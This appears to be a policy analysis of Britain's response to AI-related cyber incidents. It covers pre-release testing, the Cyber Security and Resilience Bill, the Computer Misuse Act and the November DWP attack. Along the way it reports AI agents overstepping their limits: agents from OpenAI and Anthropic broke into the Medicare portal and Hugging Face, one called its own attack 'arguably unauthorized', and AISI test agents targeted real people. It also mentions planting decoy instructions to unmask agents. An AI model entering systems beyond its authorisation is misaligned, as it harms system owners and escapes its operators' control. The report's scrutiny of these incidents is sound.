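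In a letter on 23 September to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He went a little further in the Cabinet Office press release of 12 October, promising to "legislate wherever necessary", but he did not say that laws on access or release were necessary.

A British law would have limits anyway. Parliament could ban companies from selling untested models in Britain, which would matter to developers that want British customers. But it could not easily stop an American company from building a model, running it in California or selling it elsewhere. A legal demand for early access could also conflict with a request from the US government not to share the model.

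International agreement might avoid some of this. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and has proposed independent verification of how AI is developed as one principle. But the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and he has said the world cannot wait until then to act (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

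Even without new powers, testing a model before release can give defenders time to prepare. If AISI finds that an unreleased model can get through a common type of network, the NCSC can tell hospitals and ministries what to fix before anyone outside the company can use the model against them. AISI needs early access to the model for this, but the government does not need to stop the release.

### What Narayan asked of the developers

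Narayan could not order the companies to do anything, so he appealed to them, and he named no penalty for those that ignored him. He urged them to listen when their scientists warn of serious dangers, to investigate anything unexpected that their models do, and not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. He also said, "I want the labs to be honest," according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026), which drew on the Guardian's report.

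Some of the scientists Narayan wanted the companies to heed had already left. At a hearing the next day, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they had quit over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The first panel included Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist.

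A former OpenAI researcher told MPs that AI companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). The researcher also described an Anthropic employee who had considered a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. This second-hand account of one person's guess is poor evidence of the true probability, but it does show that some people who build these systems take the possibility seriously.

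The MPs put this evidence straight to the companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on the second panel. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, who was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government set up the institute. Three weeks earlier, the committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) had listed possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent testing, or whether the law should require it before release.

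The companies did not agree on an answer, according to Byrne, who described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". OpenAI would not promise MPs that its agents had stopped misbehaving, telling them, "I cannot assure the committee" (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). A firm assurance would have been hard to believe, because OpenAI had twice been slow that summer to notice what its own agents were doing.

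Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, appeared last, alongside senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department. Byrne said afterwards that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". Byrne is a Labour MP, so his criticism of the Labour government is harder to dismiss as party politics.

At the end of November, De Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's other director, wrote to Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times reported that they told him current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain".

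Narayan asked developers to withhold any system whose risks they cannot adequately control, but his own experts have no reliable evidence that anyone will be able to control much more capable systems. A developer that accepted both his demand and their assessment might have to stop releasing better models for some time.

### Would a test before release have stopped the summer's incidents?

Testing before release would mostly not have helped, because the agents caused these incidents before they were due for release or in tests unrelated to a release. The Medicare agent ran on an experimental model inside OpenAI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI hacking test, and one of the break-ins by Anthropic's agents involved an unreleased research model. If AISI receives a model shortly before its launch, the developer may already have been running it for months,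 sometimes with internet access.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had done what Narayan asked by not releasing the system, but the agent got into the portal anyway. His request that companies investigate unexpected behaviour fits the summer's events much better. In late May, OpenAI staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, and a proper investigation then might have prevented the Hugging Face incident in July.

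The business committee identified ten gaps, including the absence of safety evidence before release and, separately, weak controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally. AISI could help with the second problem if developers let it examine models during training or inspect the computing environments where they run their agents. That would require much more of the companies than lending AISI a nearly finished model, and at present it would be voluntary.

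More testing also brings some risk, because each test of a dangerous agent gives it another chance to escape. AISI learned this in July, when agents in its own exercise targeted real people.

Testing before release is more useful against AI-enabled attacks, since most criminals have to use released models. Better safeguards can hinder these criminals, at least when the model runs on the developer's computers, but are far less useful on a downloadable model because users can remove them. The business committee noted that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more downloadable models.

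AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If it stays this short, an evaluation of the best American model in October gives British hospitals and councils a rough idea of the cyber capabilities that anyone could download by the following spring.

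## What did the government promise to do, and does it meet the risk?

Civil servants were already using AI to find flaws in the government's own software when Narayan announced his measures on 12 October, and this was the only measure that had produced results. The others were either planned or still under consideration. Funding and a draft clause followed within weeks, which is quick for Whitehall. But most of the effort goes into making British systems harder to break into, and little of it would bind the companies whose agents caused the summer's incidents.

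| Measure | Position on 12 October | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI to find flaws in government systems | Two pilots with results, "urgent extension" announced | Budget money for a flaw-hunting centre and for Cyber Shield |
| Response to incidents caused by AI agents | Plans in development | £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit |
| AI provisions in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Under consideration | Government amendment of 19 October; enforcement unlikely before 2028 |
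| Verification of AI developers' claims | To be explored | Details promised for "the coming months" |
| National Cyber Action Plan | "Upcoming" | Unpublished, due on 9 December |

### Finding the flaws first

Narayan told Parliament that two pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories, where programmers store source code. Eighteen departments took part. He announced that the work would be extended across government but gave no date, budget or target.

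The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first pilot. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to scan code that the government had already published, which attackers can also read. Published code was a convenient place to start because departments check it carefully before release, so they could show it to an AI company with little further review.

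The centre gave the teams access to the models and let them build their own methods. One team chained six AI agents, each challenging the previous one's work, and then had a person check every line. Another ran conventional scanning tools, gave the results to a model as leads, and asked it to work out whether several small flaws could be combined to break in. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for a model.

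They made 407 findings for £13,000 in fees to AI companies, or about £32 each, excluding salaries. The centre reports that departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

One of the critical flaws resembles the one in the Medicare portal. It affected an important government service's repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone could comment on a proposed change to the code, and an automated process then copied part of the comment and could run it as a command. GitHub's protections against proposed changes from strangers did not apply because the comment triggered the process. An attacker could have stolen access tokens and tampered with the code. Both flaws let a stranger run commands on a machine by typing text into a public page, so the method can find the sort of weakness that OpenAI's agent used.

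It may still miss the sites where such weaknesses are most likely. An old statistics portal might run on a supplier's software, or on code that nobody has changed for years. In its next phase, the centre planned to move from public code to closed systems and to work with more departments. Narayan also promised further work on the "highest risk systems", but a website that publishes totals, as the Medicare portal did, would probably not count as one.

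The Cabinet Office called the flaws in the headline number "potential" vulnerabilities, a word missing from Narayan's statement. In the first pilot, some findings were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had guarded against in another way. The centre says its staff dealt with false positives but gives no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much checking each real flaw required. They also cannot tell how many flaws the models missed.

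Agents found possible flaws much faster than people could confirm them, and each confirmed flaw then had to wait in the ordinary queue for repairs. Similarly, when the AI Security Institute used AI to look for set-up mistakes in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave clearer and more useful results. In November the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. Organisations will still have to pay to replace the outdated systems that AI identifies.

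The choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it. With a well-designed process, many models slightly behind the best did about as well at scanning code. So if the US government interrupted Britain's early access again, this programme would probably suffer less than AISI's testing.

The October budget included more money for AI cyber defence. According to Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, the NCSC will get £70 million for a centre that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, whose agents would find and fix weaknesses across government and critical infrastructure. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the aim as "agentic detection, analysis and response". Detection and analysis could help fairly soon. Automatic response is harder, and Dave Chismon of the NCSC regards making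 it safe enough as an unsolved problem.

### When an agent causes an emergency

Narayan told Parliament that the government was only "taking the first steps" on incident response. Officials at the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport were working out how to establish what an agent had done, contain it and support the people affected. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that this would take new expertise and capabilities.

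It had also warned that such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than other emergencies. One reason is that a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. The copies share a model, so they tend to try the same things, and an attack that works on one server works on every server with the same flaw. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also passed methods to each other on a message board. People respond much more slowly. Services Australia checked its security inbox once a day, while the fastest agent in AISI's Zero Energy test got through a whole network in just over five hours.

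The people harmed by an agent also can't get at the cause, as they could with a flood or a fire. A hospital can disconnect its own server, but it probably won't know whether the intruder is an agent or a person, let alone who is running it. Only the operator, or a company that provides its computers or its model, can stop all the copies at once. In the summer's cases the operator was usually an American developer, so a British response plan would depend on somebody in California knowing what the company's agents were doing and responding to British requests. That response could be slow, since OpenAI took 29 days to email Australia.

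Martin reports that the budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to deal with threats from agents acting autonomously. The unit sounds like the response team that Narayan mentioned to Parliament in September. It is the package's firmest commitment to addressing the danger his Medicare example illustrated, though its usefulness will depend on whether developers have to give it any information.

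Some parliamentarians want stronger emergency powers. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that peers had called for ministers to be able to shut down dangerous systems. The article identifies the other half of the problem as British firms' reliance on foreign technology. Computer Weekly described Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, backed by the campaign group Control AI, which would let the government close data centres in an AI emergency.

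Sobel's amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, bases its definition of an emergency on an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" that contributes to a compromise of important networks, whether the system acts on its own or under somebody's direction. The parliamentary record lists the amendment as "No decision".

The power to close a data centre would be useful if the agent were running in one in Slough. It would not stop a British equivalent of the Medicare agent, which would be running on OpenAI's systems. Closing a data centre would also cut off all its other customers, possibly including hospitals, so ministers would hesitate to use the power unless the damage was already severe.

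In November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee wrote that the government "appears complacent" about "potentially catastrophic risks", including cyber attacks by Russia, China and Iran, and that Britain was dangerously unprepared for crises that spread from one sector to another. *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reported a survey in which MPs also warned that the country was unprepared. These criticisms are mostly about hostile states and criminals, but they apply at least as much to AI agents, for which planning had barely started.

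### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require providers of essential services, such as energy, health care and drinking water, to secure their systems and report serious incidents. It extends the regulations to several kinds of company that those services now depend on.

At a Lords debate on 14 July, recorded by Westminster Brief, the government explained the bill's main additions. Large data centres would count as essential services. So would companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, because an intruder who could switch many car chargers on and off might disrupt the grid. The bill also covers medium-sized and large firms that manage other organisations' computers, because their deep access to customers' systems makes them an attractive route into those systems for attackers.

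Regulators could designate other companies as critical suppliers. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), Narayan told MPs in February that size was "not a complete or perfect proxy" for risk, and that the critical supplier provisions could catch smaller firms. He was talking about small technology businesses, but by October the provisions had become the most likely way to regulate some of the world's largest AI companies.

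Government departments come under a separate scheme, the Government Cyber Action Plan. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026) said in January that its plan would hold them to standards equivalent to the bill's. In *2026 Statement on the Government Cyber Action Plan*, Murray (2026) promised over £210 million and said a new Government Cyber Unit would hold departments to account. A British version of the Medicare portal, run by a ministry, would probably fall under this plan and not the bill.

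When Burnham split responsibility for AI and cyber security between departments in July, James Morris, head of the cyber think tank CSBR, warned that the bill could stall, according to Out-Law. But by late October it had reached its last substantive stage for amendments. The longer delay came earlier, as officials had finished the core provisions by 2022, according to Martin. AI models released this winter will be very old by the time the bill is enforced, which Martin writes is not likely before 2028.

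### Near misses and AI developers

In February an MP proposed amendments that would have added AI to the bill's rules on reporting incidents. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, the government replied that this would put "undue priority" on one source of risk, that the bill was "technology-agnostic", and that it preferred to deal with AI risks "primarily at the point of use". The MP withdrew the amendment. MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reports that senior lawmakers also complained that the bill did not deal with AI effectively.

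The government's argument for regulating AI at the point of use made sense when the worry was a hospital using a badly chosen AI tool. It doesn't fit the Medicare case well, because nobody in Australia was using OpenAI's agent, so the Australian agency had no point of use to regulate.

By 12 October the government had changed its mind. Narayan said it was considering how the rules could deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control, including how organisations might identify and report near misses. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when an AISI test agent proposed malicious code and a volunteer refused it.

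Earlier written evidence to the bill committee, published by UK Parliament, argued that the bill judges how serious an incident is by criteria such as the number of users and the size of the area affected. If an autonomous system did something strange and worrying that affected nobody, its operator would have no duty to report it. The submission also objected that regulators would not have to share incident reports with AISI, which needs them to spot patterns.

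A near-miss rule would help only if it applied to the developers, because they had the evidence in their records. Organisations that hadn't noticed an intrusion, like Services Australia, would have had nothing to report. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among the ten gaps it identified.

The government introduced an amendment on 19 October, a week after saying it was still considering one. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult the industry and put the detail in secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually approve or reject but not amend. The amendment lets ministers make rules, and companies have no new duties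 until they do.

Smith's (2026) opinion article for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a much more dramatic account. She writes that if a power company uses an AI model, the model and its developer could both come under the bill as a critical supplier, wherever the developer is. By her account, the government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and punish it for refusing.

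She objects that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine this, on Monday 26 October. Her complaint is fair because Narayan had said he would consider proposals with parliamentarians and technical experts, and a week is not long for that. The promised consultation on the detailed rules addresses only part of her complaint.

Smith also fears that regulation will delay British access to the best models, which defenders need. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Those delays happened without the new clause, so they are little evidence of what it would add. The government's pilot also suggests that defenders can find many flaws with slightly older models. But if a few companies did withhold their best models from Britain for months, criminals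 with stolen or resold access could use them while British defenders waited.

### Would the bill bind the developer of a trespassing agent?

A developer would not fall outside the bill just because it is American. The new categories cover companies that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established, according to *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* by the law firm Travers Smith.

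Without the October clause, the bill probably would not require an AI developer to report an incident in Britain like the one at the Medicare portal. The bill places duties on essential services, such as water companies, and can extend them to the firms that supply those services. OpenAI supplied nothing to the Medicare portal. Its agent reached the portal as it might reach any website. The victim of a similar incident in Britain might have to report it, if it ran an essential service and the effects were large enough.

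The new clause could change this indirectly. OpenAI and its main competitors sell models to many businesses, some of which presumably run essential services in Britain. If ministers designated a developer as a critical supplier on that basis, they could ask how it tests its systems. It is less clear whether they could also ask about an experimental agent it has never sold, because the supply relationship covers the product. This is an important gap, since the agents in the summer's incidents were mostly in internal tests. If ministers want the clause to prevent a British equivalent of the Medicare breach, the secondary legislation will have to cover internal agents explicitly.

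The business committee wants AI developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm. That duty would better cover an agent that enters systems without permission, because it would apply even if the developer had no contract with the systems' owners. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee's report, so its reply would be due in January 2027.

### The Computer Misuse Act

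Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 already bans breaking into computers, but it was written with human hackers in mind. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to get access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that it is.

An AI agent isn't a person in English law, so a prosecutor has to look for a person behind it. This is straightforward when somebody sends an agent to steal data. The burglar who tells an agent to find the gardening club's home addresses by whatever means it takes has the intent and knowledge the Act requires. It doesn't help him that the agent typed the stolen password, or that he didn't know which file the addresses were in, since the Act doesn't require him to have had a particular file in mind.

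The club's secretary has neither intent nor knowledge, and nobody has shown that the OpenAI staff whose agent entered the Medicare portal had either. The Act's test is what a person knew, so an agent's reasoning doesn't meet it, even when the agent writes that its attack is "arguably unauthorized", as one of the Hugging Face attackers did.

Cases are harder when staff have been warned, as OpenAI's were in June, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. English courts can infer intent when someone foresaw a result as virtually certain, but knowing that an agent has misbehaved before and might again is much weaker than that. Running the agent anyway may be careless, but carelessness isn't an offence under section 1.

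Under other sections of the Act, a person can be guilty by being reckless about harm. Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer, and section 3ZA covers acts that cause or risk serious damage, for example to human welfare or national security. But both sections also require the person to know, when doing the act, that it is unauthorised. A developer that thinks its agent is confined to a simulation doesn't know that, however rashly it has set up the test. The Act therefore works fairly well against AI-enabled attacks but badly against unauthorised agent actions.

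The Act can apply to a person abroad if the target computer is in Britain, but bringing an American engineer to trial in Britain would be harder.

The government plans to reform the Act through a National Security Bill next year, according to Martin. He reports a dispute over whether the changes would protect security researchers, who can break the current law by testing other people's systems even with good intentions. A new offence of recklessly releasing an agent would be a different kind of reform. It could also apply to some researchers, perhaps including those at AISI, whose own test agents bothered real people in July.

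Civil liability looks more promising, because a negligence claim doesn't require proof of a guilty mind. Martin notes that the government promised in the budget to consult next year on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The Joint Committee on Human Rights had complained in September that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. In the Medicare case, nobody else was using the system, so OpenAI had no customer to pass liability on to. But a victim would still have to show a loss, and the owner of a statistics website has lost little if the only damage is one stray test file.

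### Checking what developers say

Narayan's pledge on verification was the vaguest. The government would "explore" how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders check what AI developers say about their systems. The Cabinet Office promised more details on support for this work "in the coming months".

AISI's tests show how a model behaves in front of the tester, whereas verification would check statements about things the tester can't see, such as how a company trained the model or what it is running in its data centres. Hardware could help. For instance, chips could keep a record of their work that the company could not alter, and an inspector could compare it with the company's account without seeing its secrets. Engineers would have to make such a record hard to fake and cheap enough to use on a very large number of chips.

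The summer's incidents suggest how independent verification of safety claims could help. Australia, for example, largely has to trust that OpenAI's new measures will prevent a repeat. The business committee also lists the lack of such verification among the gaps it identifies. Exploring the idea is reasonable while the techniques are immature, but it offers no protection in the next year or two.

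The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce is in charge of the wider programme. Its chair, Lord Vallance, is a former government chief scientific adviser and reports directly to Burnham. That gives the taskforce a chance to settle arguments between departments, which it will probably have to do because different ministers are now responsible for AI, cyber security and national security. In his statement, Narayan mentioned the taskforce's role briefly and gave it no targets or deadlines.

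The budget made a firmer promise to AISI, of £120 million over four years. If this is on top of its existing £66 million a year, its annual funding will rise by nearly half. The money will help the institute hire and keep staff whom AI companies also want, but it does not give AISI any right to see those companies' models.

### The National Cyber Action Plan

Narayan left the country's general cyber security to the National Cyber Action Plan, which the government had not yet published. This plan covers the wider economy and is separate from January's plan for government departments. Ministers first intended to publish the national plan by the end of 2025. They postponed it in July, when Keir Starmer resigned as Prime Minister, and then missed a mid-November date. Martin's sources gave the new date as 9 December.

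Baroness Northover, a Liberal Democrat on the Lords resilience committee, said the absence of a plan was "not just frustrating, it is serious". A government spokesperson replied that ministers remained committed to publishing it, and officials argue that much has been done in the meantime. The budget money and the pilots support that claim. But a plan is supposed to show organisations who should do what and by when, and Martin's sources say the important details will be in the plan's timetable.

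Security Minister Dan Jarvis released the main proposal early, on 3 December, through the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). It would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, and require medium-sized and large businesses to report ransomware attacks. Both changes need the National Security Bill. The plan also includes £90 million to help smaller businesses get NCSC services, which appears to be the money for the wider economy that Narayan mentioned in September.

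The ban is meant to make attacks unprofitable. It could deter criminals who choose their victims for the money, including those who use AI agents, if they believe that a hospital with its records locked won't pay. It won't deter a state that wants to cause disruption. It also wouldn't stop an agent that gets into a server while researching medical spending, because the agent isn't seeking a ransom, and the new reporting duty wouldn't cover that case either.

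The Cabinet Office puts the budget's cyber security package at £154 million, about 1% of the almost £15 billion it says cyber attacks cost British organisations each year. This is not a fair measure of the total effort, because private companies are supposed to pay for most of their own security, but it shows how much the government is relying on them. The government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, which asks boards to take cyber security seriously and look after their supply chains, is voluntary.

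Ministers have said little about what may be the part of the plan most relevant to agents. People familiar with it told Martin that it would probably draw on a lecture by the NCSC's Richard Horne in June. Horne wanted the government to work with the private owners of cloud, technology and telecommunications networks to "disrupt attacker activity" there, before it reaches individual organisations. A cloud company can see traffic to thousands of customers at once, so it is much more likely than a council with one technician to notice an agent trying the same technique on all of them.

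## Has such a breach happened in Britain since?

Britain has probably had a breach since Narayan's speech, and AI probably helped cause it, but the government believes it was deliberate. On 26 November 2026, 45 days after he spoke at Imperial, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected suspicious activity in its systems. The DWP spends more than any other British department and pays the state pension and most working-age benefits.

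### A week of disruption

The department noticed the activity on the Thursday evening and began taking services offline. At 8.11 the next morning the DWP (2026) announced that it had done this "as a precaution". It was investigating with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. According to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a digest of press coverage, the affected services included online pension services, applications for Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) and personal independence payments (a disability benefit), and Tell Us Once, which bereaved families use to report a death to several public bodies at once.

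On Friday, Downing Street would not rule out a hack. On Saturday 28 November, the Department for Work and Pensions confirmed a deliberate attack, as Pylas (2026) reported in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*. Staff had their internal systems back by then, according to ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026), which drew on the Guardian.

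The department said throughout that it was paying pensions and benefits as normal. Insiders told the Guardian that the department would have sent Friday's payments earlier in the week, so those payments were weak evidence for its claim. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) records that some claimants reported missed or late payments. Some payments go astray in any week, so these complaints don't show that the payment system had failed.

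Claimants had more trouble giving the department information. Self-employed people on Universal Credit must report their earnings every month, and for several days they had to do so at a jobcentre or by phone. The DWP moved 600 extra staff to its phone lines on Monday 30 November, and a later report gave the number as 1,400. People who could not make a new claim online were told they could have it backdated where appropriate. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* included guidance on avoiding sanctions, which are benefit cuts for missing an obligation.

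Universal Credit came back online on Wednesday 2 December, but pensions and personal independence payments stayed offline. The next day, Peters reported that access might come and go at first (*Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, 2026). On 7 December, Lilian Greenwood, answering for the Department for Work and Pensions, told an MP that self-employed claimants could report their earnings online again. She did not mention pensions or disability benefits. On 3 December she had told another MP that the department had not estimated what the incident cost it (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

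### Did the attackers get in?

On 29 November, the Press Association's McKeon (2026) called the DWP incident an "attempted hack" in *Cyber attacks could become more frequent, minister warns after DWP incident*, following the department's description the day before of "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems". The News International's *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks amid DWP hack* (2026), published the same day, called it a "major breach", but the minister it quotes, Education Secretary Lucy Powell, also spoke only of an "unauthorized attempt".

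Officials never said that the attempt had failed, though. Greenwood's answer of 7 December, in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), refers to "suspicious activity within our systems". Activity within a system usually means that somebody has got past at least the outermost defences, but the phrase could also describe a rejected login on an internal server.

The DWP's notice of 29 November also suggests that the attackers may have got in. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) quotes the department as still investigating "whether any information has been accessed or removed", which would be unnecessary if investigators were sure that the attackers had never got in. The long outage is consistent with a break-in too, since a department that suspects an intruder has to check each system before reconnecting it, but the DWP could also have been very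 cautious.

On balance, the attackers probably got into at least one system. That would make the incident a breach even if they took nothing.

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that there was "no evidence at this point that personal data has been taken". Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that some of the affected systems held personal data. The DWP said it had found "no evidence of customer data loss". That does not rule out an intruder reading records without copying them, or taking something other than customer data, such as staff passwords. The DWP also made this statement only three days after the attack, when investigators may not yet have read most of the logs.

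The public may not learn much more about the attack, because Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, would not commit to disclosing its full scope, origin and cost, or how many people it affected. He argued that too much detail could help future attackers. That is a reasonable argument for withholding how the attackers got in, at least until other departments have closed the same route, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of people affected.

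### What ministers said about AI

Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated an attack using AI tools. Later in the same answer he said "we are confirming that ...". Downing Street said only that day that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI. McFadden told the Commons that the department believed the attack was "deliberate and malicious" and "enabled by AI tools".

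Burnham's second version was the strongest, but he offered no extra evidence for it. The government has not said which agency made the assessment or how the attackers used AI, and the DWP did not mention AI in its notice of 29 November, so "suggested" is the safest of the official words.

AI's involvement is still plausible. Two days before this attack, the NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Burnham said the NCSC had logged more of them in November than in the previous six months combined (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). Burnham gave no totals, so the comparison could mean dozens of attacks or thousands.

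Canada made a similar announcement on the same day. Its government had found unauthorised activity in its networks that "appears to be" the work of malicious people using AI-enabled tools. The foreign ministry first noticed it on 25 November, the day before the DWP attack, and the first target was a system for import and export permits. The timing alone doesn't show that the same people were responsible, and Canada has published no technical evidence either.

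Ministers also had reasons to emphasise AI. An attack using powerful new tools sounds harder to prevent than one that exploited an old, unrepaired weakness. Helen Whately, who shadows McFadden for the Conservatives, pointed out that the DWP had listed cyber security as a high risk in its own annual report. Burnham was promoting an international agreement on AI at the same hearing, and told MPs that the technology was at a "tipping point". The claim about the DWP may still be true, but this is a reason to want evidence beyond a minister's word.

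### Why speed is weak evidence

As Martin noted, Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack. An attack's speed is weak evidence that an agent carried it out, because attackers have automated their work for decades. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a few hundred bytes of code with no AI, infected most of the vulnerable database servers on the internet within about ten minutes. Today an attacker could ask a chatbot to write a program and then run it himself, so an attack could be fast and AI-enabled without involving an agent.

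An attack's speed is weak evidence that an agent carried it out. If nine in ten attacks by agents were noticeably fast, and so were six in ten attacks by people running programs that a chatbot wrote, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the chance of an agent from 50% to only 60% after learning that the attack was fast.

Burnham was also describing what officials saw "when the attack became apparent", which may have been only its last stage. An intruder can spend weeks quietly looking around, then move quickly once they know where everything is.

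The "nature" of the activity could be more informative, depending on what he meant. Unlike an ordinary program, which works through a fixed list of steps, an agent changes its approach after an error, often within seconds. The DWP's server logs should show the timing of each request, and also the commands if staff had set the logs to record them. Defenders can also plant text on a decoy server that a language model would take for an instruction, and an intruder that obeys it is very probably an agent.

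Even then, investigators would not know whether somebody had told the agent to break in or it had done so on its own during an innocent task, because it could use the same model and work at the same pace in either case. The best evidence would be the agent's own records, including the task its operator gave it. OpenAI had such records for the Medicare breach. If the attackers used a downloaded model, the records would exist only on the machines that ran it, which police would have to find.

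Failing that, investigators can look at what the intruder did. A ransom demand, an attempt to copy claimants' records or a hidden way back in would point to a person with a plan. An intruder that searched for benefit statistics and left a test file would look much more like OpenAI's agent. McFadden's phrase "deliberate and malicious" implies that officials had seen evidence of the first kind, but the government has not published it.

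### The reviews and the warnings

Powell told Sky News on 29 November that attacks on government departments could become "potentially more frequent". She declined to speculate about whether Russia or another state was responsible, and said the government was putting more resources into cyber resilience. The word "potentially" made her warning less definite than Narayan's.

McFadden announced three reviews. In the first, the government's chief information security officer will examine the attack and how the DWP handled it. The second, led by experts, will assess how resilient the department's digital systems are. The third will look at speeding up cyber defence across Whitehall. Constantin reported that the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, would review defences across government.

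This last exercise, which Downing Street called "rapid", may not reveal much new about the general state of departments' security. In January the government had already admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed and that it could not secure every government organisation against known weaknesses by 2030. A quick search for other departments with the weakness used against the DWP would be more useful, if investigators know what that weakness was.

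Ministers also plan an amendment on whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover government services. If it did, departments could have the same duty to report incidents as water companies and hospitals.

Narayan told the BBC on 2 December that nobody yet knew whether a state was behind the attack, and suggested that people consider opening a second bank account. "I personally do have two bank accounts," he said, explaining that a second one would "add a bit of resilience" (Slashdot, *Britons Should Open Two Bank Accounts In Case of AI Cyberattacks*, 2026). Woollacott (2026), in *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*, reported that the suggestion reflected concern that AI-related disruption could leave millions of people unable to get at their cash.

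The advice is sensible for anyone with money to divide between two banks. It would not have helped a claimant locked out of Universal Credit, whose problem was with the department that pays the money, not the bank that receives it. Telling people how to manage if a bank's defences fail is consistent with Narayan's October warning about the country's defences, but the advice applies equally to an ordinary computer fault, so it is not evidence about agents.

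### Was Narayan right?

The answer depends on what Narayan meant by a breach. His sentence can be read in at least three ways, and the events up to 7 December fit some much better than others.

| Reading of the October warning | Result so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of British defences | Came true | November breaches at Next and Asos, and probably the DWP |
| An AI-enabled breach | Probably came true | The DWP attack, if the attackers got in and ministers are right about AI |
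| A breach by an agent acting without authorisation | Unresolved | The DWP attack does not count if it was deliberate |

The News International lists breaches in November at the clothing retailers Next and Asos. If "our own cyber defences" meant the whole country's, these are enough to make Narayan's prediction correct. He deserves little credit for that, because at the rate in the NCSC's annual review, Britain would have about ten nationally significant incidents in any 45 days. If he meant only the government's defences, the prediction depends on whether anyone got into the DWP.

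The DWP attack was an AI-enabled breach only if the attackers both got in and used AI. Someone who thinks each of these is 80% likely, and independent of the other, should put the chance of both at 64%. That counts as "likely" on the probability yardstick, but is well short of the certainty in Burnham's second version. Either figure could change quickly if the government published its findings.

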